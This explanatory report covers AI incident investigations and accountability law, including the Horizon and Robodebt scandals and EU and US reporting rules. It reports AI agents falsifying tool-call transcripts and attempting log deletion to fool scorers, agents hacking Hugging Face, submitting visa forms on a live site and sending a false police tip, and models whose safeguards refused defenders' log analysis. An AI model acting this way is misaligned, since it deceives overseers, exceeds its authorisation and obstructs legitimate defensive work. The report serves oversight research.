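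### Transcripts that the agents had falsified

The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so many tried to alter the record. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified tool calls, where the transcript shows a command or result that differs from what happened on the computer, in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7 percent. For example, one agent appeared to run a command that should have displayed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST".

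All the falsifications the team found were small, obvious tests, and the preparations were visible earlier in the same transcripts. The true share is probably somewhat higher than 7 percent because the automated search missed at least one known case. Many agents also aimed to delete earlier entries, but the team found no case of one succeeding. A perfect deletion would leave no trace, but the team argues that the agents would probably have made intermediate attempts first, and it saw none.

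OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them, and they guess that a scoring model would have read the same kind of transcript. These accounts are hard to reconcile. Both could be true if the graders and monitors use a separate record, but neither report establishes whether they do.

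The falsified entries are a real-world example of what Dai and colleagues demonstrated with coding agents, that a log can be false from the moment the software writes it. Investigators noticed the entries because the agents discussed the tampering in their reasoning, apparently assuming that the scorer would not read it. An agent that kept its intentions out of its reasoning would be much harder to catch without a separate log of what the computer did.

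### Was it an independent investigation?

Critics argued that OpenAI's terms had prevented a real investigation. Three people had six days to study an attack by hundreds of agents. OpenAI chose the dates and excluded the question of how the behaviour arose. The investigators couldn't run the main model and had to trust an analyst that was itself a participant. OpenAI could redact the report and could decline to invite the same people after the next incident. Some critics wanted investigators to have access and editorial independence comparable to the NTSB's, imposed by law if necessary.

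Wijk and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They write that they knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

The best reply to the critics is that OpenAI gave the team more access when its first offer proved inadequate. After the first visit, the researchers reported that they couldn't draw confident conclusions. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them nearly complete transcripts, and they learned only then that agents had successfully falsified some of the records. OpenAI also gave them access while its own inquiry was still under way, raised the limits on how quickly they could run Sol, and did not stop them from describing the gaps in their evidence.

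But OpenAI was free to refuse each of those requests. In early August the team proposed a broader set of data, and OpenAI initially chose to go ahead without it because assembling it would take time. If the company had kept to that decision, the published report would have been based on about 30 percent of the relevant activity and might not have mentioned falsified transcripts. The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did during one week, but readers still depend on OpenAI to explain where that behaviour came from.

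### What METR thinks investigators need

METR had set out its requirements before its team arrived at OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises METR's proposal that AI companies keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the investigations. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

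A thorough inquiry would establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards. It would follow the agents' reasoning, look for deception and collusion, and test whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. It would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's planned changes would address the causes. The table compares the access METR wants with the access its team had at OpenAI.

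| What METR wants | What the team had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | Eventually, transcripts covering a little over 90 percent of message-board activity from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
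| Ideally, experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes | Outside the agreed scope |

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing narrower findings first. The last item would be expensive because it could require retraining large models. Searching the training data is probably better value, because it would show how often similar behaviour had occurred before the incident and whether training had rewarded it. Outsiders most need to check this part of OpenAI's account.

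### METR's terms with Anthropic

METR obtained broader terms from Anthropic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) announced an agreement for METR to investigate the Claude intrusions independently. METR may read transcripts from outside the incident period, and Anthropic allows its employees to share confidential information. The initial term is eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. If the term began when Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September, it ended in early November. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December.

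A second arrangement covers Anthropic's work more generally. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) describes "employee-like access" for a METR team. Six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to the Ukrainian article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood* (Sizov, 2026). Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators station in large banks.

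Under these terms, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. The earlier terms were much more restrictive. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have blocked the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

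Even limited redactions can remove the evidence readers need most. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* drew on internal data to estimate how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could have helped other developers speed up their work.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with bank supervision, arguing that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges notes that the rules for financial auditors would treat some of these relationships as conflicts of interest. METR has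 previously said that it did not claim to audit companies or provide meaningful oversight.

Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published the October terms, which address the veto but not the question of authority. A bank cannot make its examiners leave, whereas METR's access depends on an agreement with the company. The social ties are harder to avoid, because few people know how to investigate an advanced model and many of them have worked together. The NTSB has a similar shortage of expertise, but it directs the specialists from the company involved and makes the final decision itself.

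### Models that refused to read the evidence

According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse its logs with Anthropic's Claude models while the attacker was still unidentified, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from someone planning one.

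The team switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and used it to reconstruct a timeline of about 17,600 events. They ran it on Hugging Face's own computers, which also kept the logs, which contained stolen credentials, inside the company. OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into a programme that places fewer restrictions on approved defenders. METR's team had the same problem at OpenAI, where safeguards against hacking interfered with the analysis until the company provided a version of Sol without them.

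Relaxing the safeguards for anyone who claims to be investigating an attack would help attackers too. A company can instead get approval from a model provider in advance, or keep a capable open-weight model ready on its own machines. It could test either arrangement during a mock inquiry by checking whether the model will read a realistic attack log.

### The unpublished inquiry into the Minab strike

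A government can have full legal power to investigate and still publish nothing. During the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

The American military was using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The role of either system in the Minab strike is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he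 doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026) reports that in June the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

These accounts don't necessarily contradict one another. Software that worked as designed could have presented a target based on old information, and the people who approved the strike could have trusted it too readily. To find out, an independent investigator would need the target's record, the date of each source behind it, the system's output, and what the reviewers saw on their screens. The investigator would also need to know how long the reviewers had to decide and who received the warnings. Amodei's answer suggests that Anthropic may not have the logs needed to establish Claude's role, which would leave the military as the main source of evidence about its own strike.

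## What can a person harmed by an automated decision find out?

METR's team had about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI and still could not answer every question. A person accused, refused or billed by an automated system usually starts with only a letter stating the result. The organisation that sent it has the logs, the software and the history of similar complaints.

The two main cases here are the Post Office's Horizon system in Britain and the Robodebt scheme in Australia. Both used conventional software with no machine learning. Engineers could read every rule, yet thousands of people spent years unable to prove that they had done nothing wrong. The cases are therefore a good guide to what a review needs besides a readable program.

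### What Horizon recorded and who could see it

Horizon was an accounting system, built by Fujitsu, that was introduced in Post Office branches from 1999. The branches were run by self-employed subpostmasters. If a branch had less cash than Horizon showed, the Post Office usually demanded that the subpostmaster pay the difference, and it could bring its own prosecutions. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), more than 900 subpostmasters were convicted on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015.

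Horizon logged each transaction at the counter with a time and a user name, and copied the entries to a central audit store that Fujitsu ran. Subpostmasters could see only a few weeks of their own transactions and had no access to the store. The Post Office did have access, but its contract limited how many requests it could make each year without paying extra. According to the High Court's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019), the Post Office did not routinely consult the full audit data before deciding who was responsible for a disputed shortfall.

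Fujitsu's support staff also kept a Known Error Log, which described faults in the software and how to work around them, but defendants did not receive it. When 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office together, the Post Office at first resisted disclosing the log and disputed its relevance. The log later became some of the most important evidence in the case.

Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went to prison in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. In the weeks before her trial, Fujitsu and Post Office staff discussed a bug that had put the accounts of about 60 branches out of balance. In their notes, they warned of a "potential impact upon ongoing legal cases", but nobody told her lawyers. The bug may not have affected her branch, but knowing about it would have helped them challenge the claim that Horizon was reliable.

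For years the Post Office also denied that anyone could change a branch's accounts from outside. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified that his team had done so. The court found that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and that some of these would appear to come from the branch. A user name in the log therefore did not prove who had made an entry.

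### How the 2019 judgment overturned the official account

The Post Office argued that Horizon was robust and that shortfalls were almost always the fault of the branch. Mr Justice Fraser tested this against the error log, thousands of support tickets and the evidence of people who had worked on the system. The High Court's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) goes through 29 alleged bugs one by one, although the Post Office had originally acknowledged only three.

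Fraser found that the first version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that its bugs had caused false shortfalls many times. He compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat. The trial did not decide what had caused each claimant's losses, which would have required each branch's records.

The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, including Misra's. Parliament quashed hundreds more through an Act in May 2024, nearly 25 years after the first branches received the system.

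Some cases are still open. Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports on about 100 benefits fraud prosecutions that the Department for Work and Pensions brought with the Post Office's support. Other subpostmasters are appealing against convictions that relied on Capture, an earlier Post Office program. Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an influential group told the Post Office that those convictions were clearly unsafe and criticised it for opposing the appeals.

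In July 2025, the public inquiry published the first volume of its report, which covers the human cost and compensation. Its chair left the causes of the scandal for a second volume. The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026) links to a dashboard of the inquiry's recommendations, which the government updated in October 2026.

### The presumption that the computer was right

In England and Wales, criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, thought this requirement unnecessary, and Parliament repealed it in 1999, as the Post Office was introducing Horizon in its branches. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of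 academics who study AI in criminal justice, recounts this history in its advice to the government.

A defendant can rebut the presumption with evidence of a fault. But that evidence is likely to be in the other side's error log, and a court may refuse to order a search unless the defendant can say what is wrong with the system. Prosecutors have a duty to disclose material that undermines their case. In the Horizon cases, the Post Office was the investigator, the alleged victim and often the prosecutor, and it failed in that duty.

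The presumption is useful because without it, a prosecutor might need an expert to vouch for every text message and till receipt, even though nearly all of them are accurate. But any large program contains bugs, so asking whether one was "working correctly" is a poor yes-or-no question. The question suits machine learning even less, because a model can work exactly as its developers intended and still be wrong about one person in twenty.

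From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice sought views on reform through a call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*. The lawyer Stephen Mason, a long-standing critic of the presumption, told Computer Weekly that he wanted a code of practice for judges and lawyers, regularly updated by people who understand the subject. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, written after the inquiry's first volume came out, describes the presumption as still in force and calls for urgent change.

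A reasonable compromise would be to keep the presumption for records that nobody disputes. If a defendant disputes a record, the other side would have to produce the audit data, the error log and a list of everyone who could have changed the entries. An organisation that has prepared for an incident inquiry should already have all three.

### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Robodebt was a scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Australians on benefits report their income every fortnight, and the amount they receive depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The Department of Human Services compared these reports with the tax office's annual income totals and asked people to explain any mismatch. If someone did not reply or could not find payslips that might be five years old, the software divided their annual income by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight.

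Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 fortnights on a benefit with no other income. She reports everything correctly. Under a simplified benefit rule, she gets A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200 that fortnight.

| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
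| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$600 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | Not claimed | A$200 |
| False debt per fortnight | None | A$400 |

Her annual income is A$26,000 either way, but averaging assigns half of it to the months when she had no income. The software calculates that she was overpaid by A$400 a fortnight, or A$5,200 in total, although she owes nothing.

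Income averaging is accurate for someone whose earnings never vary. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an expert witness to the official inquiry explains that steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time jobs, especially students, whose academic year does not match the tax year. These people are the most likely to need a benefit for part of a year.

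The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that it could not lawfully base a debt on averaging alone, and stopped doing so. The following year it agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement.

### Why the warnings about Robodebt failed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported in July 2023. It found that officials had known about the legal problem before the scheme began.

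The Department of Human Services outlined the plan in June 2014 without identifying the law as an obstacle. LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers, reports that the Department of Social Services took its own legal advice that November and learned that averaging did not fit the legislation. The plan continued despite the advice, and by the time ministers considered it in 2015, the proposal no longer mentioned that the law would have to change.

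Staff also raised concerns about robodebt. In 2014 Tenille Collins, an assistant director, objected that nobody had tested the proposal with policy, legal or outside experts (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). Her director shared her reservations but felt pressed for time. Other public servants told the royal commission that they had felt silenced, and some left.

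Once the scheme was running, the departments looked for support for it. *'Compromised' in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) says that in September 2017, when the legality of averaging was in question, the social services lawyers sought advice to justify it. A law firm later advised that averaging was unlawful, but that advice stayed in draft. The Commission also found that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government. The Ombudsman's 2017 report did not settle whether averaging was lawful, and the government used the report to defend the scheme. Extracts in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) include the Commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and criticism of the Ombudsman's office.

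Someone with a handful of real payslips could have demonstrated the technical fault in an afternoon. Most of the Commission's work was finding out who had known about the fault and what they did about it, which required emails, draft advice and sworn testimony that no benefit recipient could have obtained.

### Rights to an explanation in Europe

European law gives individuals more. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone when they have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law allows such a decision, the person can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars argued for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation because, as *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) points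 out, the GDPR explicitly mentions an explanation only in its preamble.

The EU Court of Justice settled much of this argument in February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer, known as CK, a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria produced an unfavourable result. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good, which made the refusal hard to understand. The agency resisted giving details, citing trade secrets.

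In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. Giving her a formula would not satisfy this, because few people could understand it. Telling her how different data about her would have changed the result might be enough. If the agency thinks an answer would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see.

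Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the same court had ruled in 2023 that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. Without that ruling, the agency might have argued that it had decided nothing, because the phone company made the final decision.

The GDPR has gaps that matter after an incident. It does not protect the data of people who have died, so the family of the man in the triage example might have no right to ask, although EU countries can add their own rules. A hospital could also reply that a nurse had made the decision.

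Article 86 of the EU's AI Act can apply even when a person took part in the decision. It applies when an organisation uses the output of a high-risk system to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person thinks the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, the affected person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include those used for credit scoring, decisions about public benefits and the triage of emergency patients. Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure, although it is also on the high-risk list. The article applies only where no other EU law already gives the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an argument that Article 86 may therefore have limited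 effect alongside the GDPR.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems but did not mention this article. However, it did postpone the rule that defines which systems are high-risk, which takes effect for the listed uses only on 2 December 2027. A company could argue that no system qualifies until then, so the right may have little practical effect before that date. Systems already on the market by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly, though those that public authorities use must comply by August 2030.

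Article 86 of the AI Act would probably not have helped the victims of Horizon or Robodebt, because the Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people.

### The smallest change that would have altered the result

The court's suggestion about different data resembles an idea in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to a person's data that would have led to another decision, such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been £46,000". The lender does not have to reveal how its model works, and the applicant gets something to check or act on. Attribution tools such as SHAP, by contrast, do not show what would have changed the decision.

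Finding the smallest change is an optimisation problem:

minimise over x′:  λ ( f(x′) − y′ )² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, x′ is the altered data, f is the model and y′ is the score needed for approval. The first term penalises altered data that misses the required score, and the computer raises the weight λ until the miss is negligible. The second term, d, measures how far the altered data is from the truth. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes, after dividing each by how much that feature typically varies between people:

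d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a person's value from the median.

An invented lender calculates an applicant's score as income minus twice their debts, both in thousands of pounds. It approves applicants who score at least 30. An applicant with an income of 34 and debts of 8 scores 34 − 16 = 18, which is 12 short. Suppose the MAD is 10 for income and 4 for debts.

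| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income up by 12, to 46 | 30 | 12/10 = 1.2 |
| Debts down by 6, to 2 | 30 | 6/4 = 1.5 |
| Income up by 6 and debts down by 3 | 30 | 0.6 + 0.75 = 1.35 |

The lender tells her that she needed an income of £46,000. But if debts varied more between customers, with a MAD of 6, paying off £6,000 would have a distance of only 1.0, and the lender would tell her about her debts instead. Both explanations are true, but a lender that wanted to avoid questions about how it treats debt could choose a distance measure that directs applicants to their income. It is therefore better to give several counterfactuals than one.

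Wachter and colleagues want these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time. How well they help someone contest a decision depends on where the fault is. The woman with the Robodebt letter could have learned that she would owe nothing if her income had been A$200 or less in each fortnight on benefit. She knew her income was zero in those fortnights, so she would have seen that the department had used a false figure. A subpostmaster would have learned that the Post Office would not have pursued her if her account had balanced. That explanation would have been accurate, but it would not have helped her contest the decision because she could not see how Horizon had calculated the balance.

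### Can one explanation expose a fault in thousands of decisions?

BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations should be detailed enough for a consumer to recognise that a company has broken the law and complain to a regulator. The regulator can then look at the whole system.

Robodebt supports this view, because the same faulty division by 26 appeared in case after case. Anyone who saw the calculation for one debt could predict what would happen to other people with irregular earnings. The government's 2019 concession came in a case that Deanna Amato brought over her own debt.

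A single complaint about Horizon, which on its own looked like user error, also led to a wider discovery. In 2015 a subpostmaster connected with the Dalmellington branch in Scotland tried to record an £8,000 cash transfer. When the screen did not clear, she pressed the key again. Horizon recorded the transfer four times, so she appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu then searched its records for the same pattern and found 112 possible cases at 88 branches over about five years.

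But the search had to come from Fujitsu. An explanation goes to one person, who may not know that anyone else is affected. Many subpostmasters remember being told by the Post Office's helpline that nobody else had the problem. In Australia, tribunal members ruled from 2017 that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Their decisions were not published. The department did not appeal, and it kept sending the same letters to other people for more than two years. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars doubt an individual right to explanation would be effective, partly because many automated decisions fall outside the GDPR's rules.

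Some faults can be found only by comparing decisions across groups. A lender might refuse 30 percent of applicants from one district and 15 percent from another, although their incomes and debts are similar. Every refused applicant could receive an accurate counterfactual, such as the income that would have led to approval, without learning that the refusal rates differ.

Aggregate evidence can also mislead. Mayer Brown's figures show about 90 convictions in the 11 years before 1999 and more than 900 in the 16 years after, an increase from about eight a year to more than 50. That increase should have alarmed someone, and it was a reason to examine the audit data. It could not replace that data, because convictions would also have risen if the new system had caught more thieves.

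The Post Office's expert witness defended Horizon by calculating, from the very large number of monthly branch accounts, that a bug was very unlikely to explain any particular claimant's loss. The judge rejected the calculation and the assumptions behind it. To see one danger in this kind of reasoning, suppose that out of 100,000 monthly accounts, the software creates a large false shortfall in 10 and theft causes a real one in another 10. The chance of a false shortfall in any given account is only 1 in 10,000. But if the Post Office investigates only the 20 accounts with large shortfalls, half of the subpostmasters it investigates are innocent.

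The most useful information for a harmed person is how many others disputed the same kind of result, how many of them were right, and what the organisation changed afterwards. Individuals rarely have a right to this information, but a group may be able to get it through a court. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that consumer organisations have been able to bring collective actions under the AI Act since 27 July 2026. In the Horizon litigation, 555 people suing together obtained the error log that people prosecuted individually had gone to prison without seeing.

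## What does the law require to be kept and reported?

A court can order a company to hand over an error log only if someone kept it, and the order may come years after the harm. To secure evidence sooner, newer AI laws require companies to keep logs, report serious incidents to a regulator within days and, in some cases, investigate the cause.

The table lists the main regimes. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and the EU has postponed part of its rules.

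| Regime | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | What they must keep | Search for a cause | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developer, whom the deployer must alert | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Logs for at least six months; technical documentation for 10 years | Developer must investigate | No routine publication |
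| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models, with the voluntary code | Developer | As above; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; the code sets 2 to 15 days | Incident documentation for five years under the code | Root-cause analysis under the code | No routine publication |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No list of incident data | No independent investigation | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
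| New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours | No list of incident data | No independent investigation | Annual reports by New York's oversight office |
| US federal practices, October 2026 (voluntary) | Organisations that train or test highly capable agents | An agent's significant uninstructed actions against its operator's controls; near misses | None in law | Evidence and tamper-resistant logs | Root-cause analysis | Voluntary sharing |
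| White House task force's demand | AI developers | Incidents involving their models | Immediately | Process still in design in October 2026 | As left | As left |
| US medical device reporting | Manufacturer; hospitals have separate duties | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurred | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed | Incident file for two years or the device's expected life, whichever is longer | Manufacturer must investigate and evaluate the cause | Redacted reports in a public database |

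### Logs under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks, monitor the system in use and notice substantial changes. The article lists the fields to record for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. A hospital's triage system would need logs too, but the article does not require them to show whether a blood pressure reading was measured or filled in by the software.

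Under Articles 19 and 26(6), the developer and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Technical documentation must be kept for 10 years. An investigator who arrives two years after a death may therefore find full documentation of the system but no logs of what it did at the time. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that these articles don't specify log fields for AI agents' tool calls, memory changes or delegation to one another.

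The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law, postponed the Act's logging duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products with their own EU safety laws, such as toys.

### Reporting a serious incident in Europe

Article 73 covers serious incidents involving high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning of harmful patterns and clear accountability for developers among the article's purposes. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the reporting deadline starts when a developer knows of a potentially serious incident and has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The developer may send an incomplete report and finish it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem.

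To protect the evidence, paragraph 6 requires a developer to tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The developer does not have to wait for permission. A careful developer would save a copy of the exact version that ran, experiment on another copy and switch the live system off if it is dangerous.

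The paragraph restricts investigations that alter the system, but it does not expressly stop a scheduled process from deleting old logs. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, advises companies to decide in advance how they will preserve evidence. The firm says the maximum fine for failing to report is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but as with the right to an explanation, a company could argue that none of the listed systems counts as high-risk until December 2027. If the invented triage software counts as a medical device, the AI Act requires a report only for a breach of fundamental-rights law, and the developer reports the patient's death under EU medical device law.

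### The code for general-purpose models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most powerful ones. Their developers must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The article does not set a reporting deadline in days or define an adequate report.

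According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to demonstrate compliance. Under the code's Commitment 9, a developer reports disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within 10 and other serious harm within 15. Until the incident is resolved, the developer updates the report at least every four weeks. It sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

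The report has to include the chain of events, the harm, the model involved and a root-cause analysis. That analysis describes the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The developer must also report related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses. These requirements allow for several contributing factors, despite the term "root cause". But they focus on the model, and a developer could meet them without explaining why its staff had ignored an alert.

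### American state laws

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a critical safety incident as one of four things:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises, which generally means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
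- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The report can be brief. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. An investigator would learn little about the causes from it.

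Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that no escape by an AI agent so far has clearly met this definition, which New York and Illinois largely share. Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026).

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object that New York's law selects models partly by the computing power used to train them. They would rather consider how autonomous a system is, where it runs and which tools it can use. They add that a company that releases a model's weights cannot see what other people's copies do. University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that open-weight models running on local machines could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. The original developer might never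 hear of such an attack, so Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to extend to the companies that deploy a model.

These deadlines generally start when a company discovers the incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the police in early October. If that had been a reportable incident in California, Anthropic could have met the 15-day deadline even though the police were not notified for about two months. A company with poor monitoring therefore has more time after an incident to report it.

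### The federal government's requests

Some companies, including carmakers and medical device manufacturers, have federal reporting duties, but Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires an AI company to report an agent's escape. Companies have used this freedom to delay reporting. OpenAI, for example, waited a month to tell Australia's government that one of its agents had breached the Medicare statistics portal, and then sent the news to a general public inbox.

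In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that the group put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process. No statute backs this demand, so it may be hard to enforce.

The next day, three federal agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) issued voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An event can qualify even if nobody outside the company is harmed. The guidance defines a near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

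This definition covers many events that the state laws miss. For example, Anthropic disclosed that a model meant to complete a practice form had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The department processed none of them and nobody was hurt, but this looks like a control incident under the federal definition. EchoLeak doesn't look like one, because an attacker planted the instructions and the agencies exclude actions directed by an adversarial source.

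The ten practices include limiting agents' access, scoring incident severity, running drills and opening a channel for outside reports. Hoefer adds that they call for companies to reconstruct what the agents did, analyse root causes and strengthen controls before work resumes. Technical standards for this are at an early stage. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection and information sharing among the areas for future work.

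### What medical device reports reveal about causes

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a much older reporting system. Medical device manufacturers must report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they recurred, so the system already covers some near misses. They must also investigate each event and evaluate its cause. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within 10 working days.

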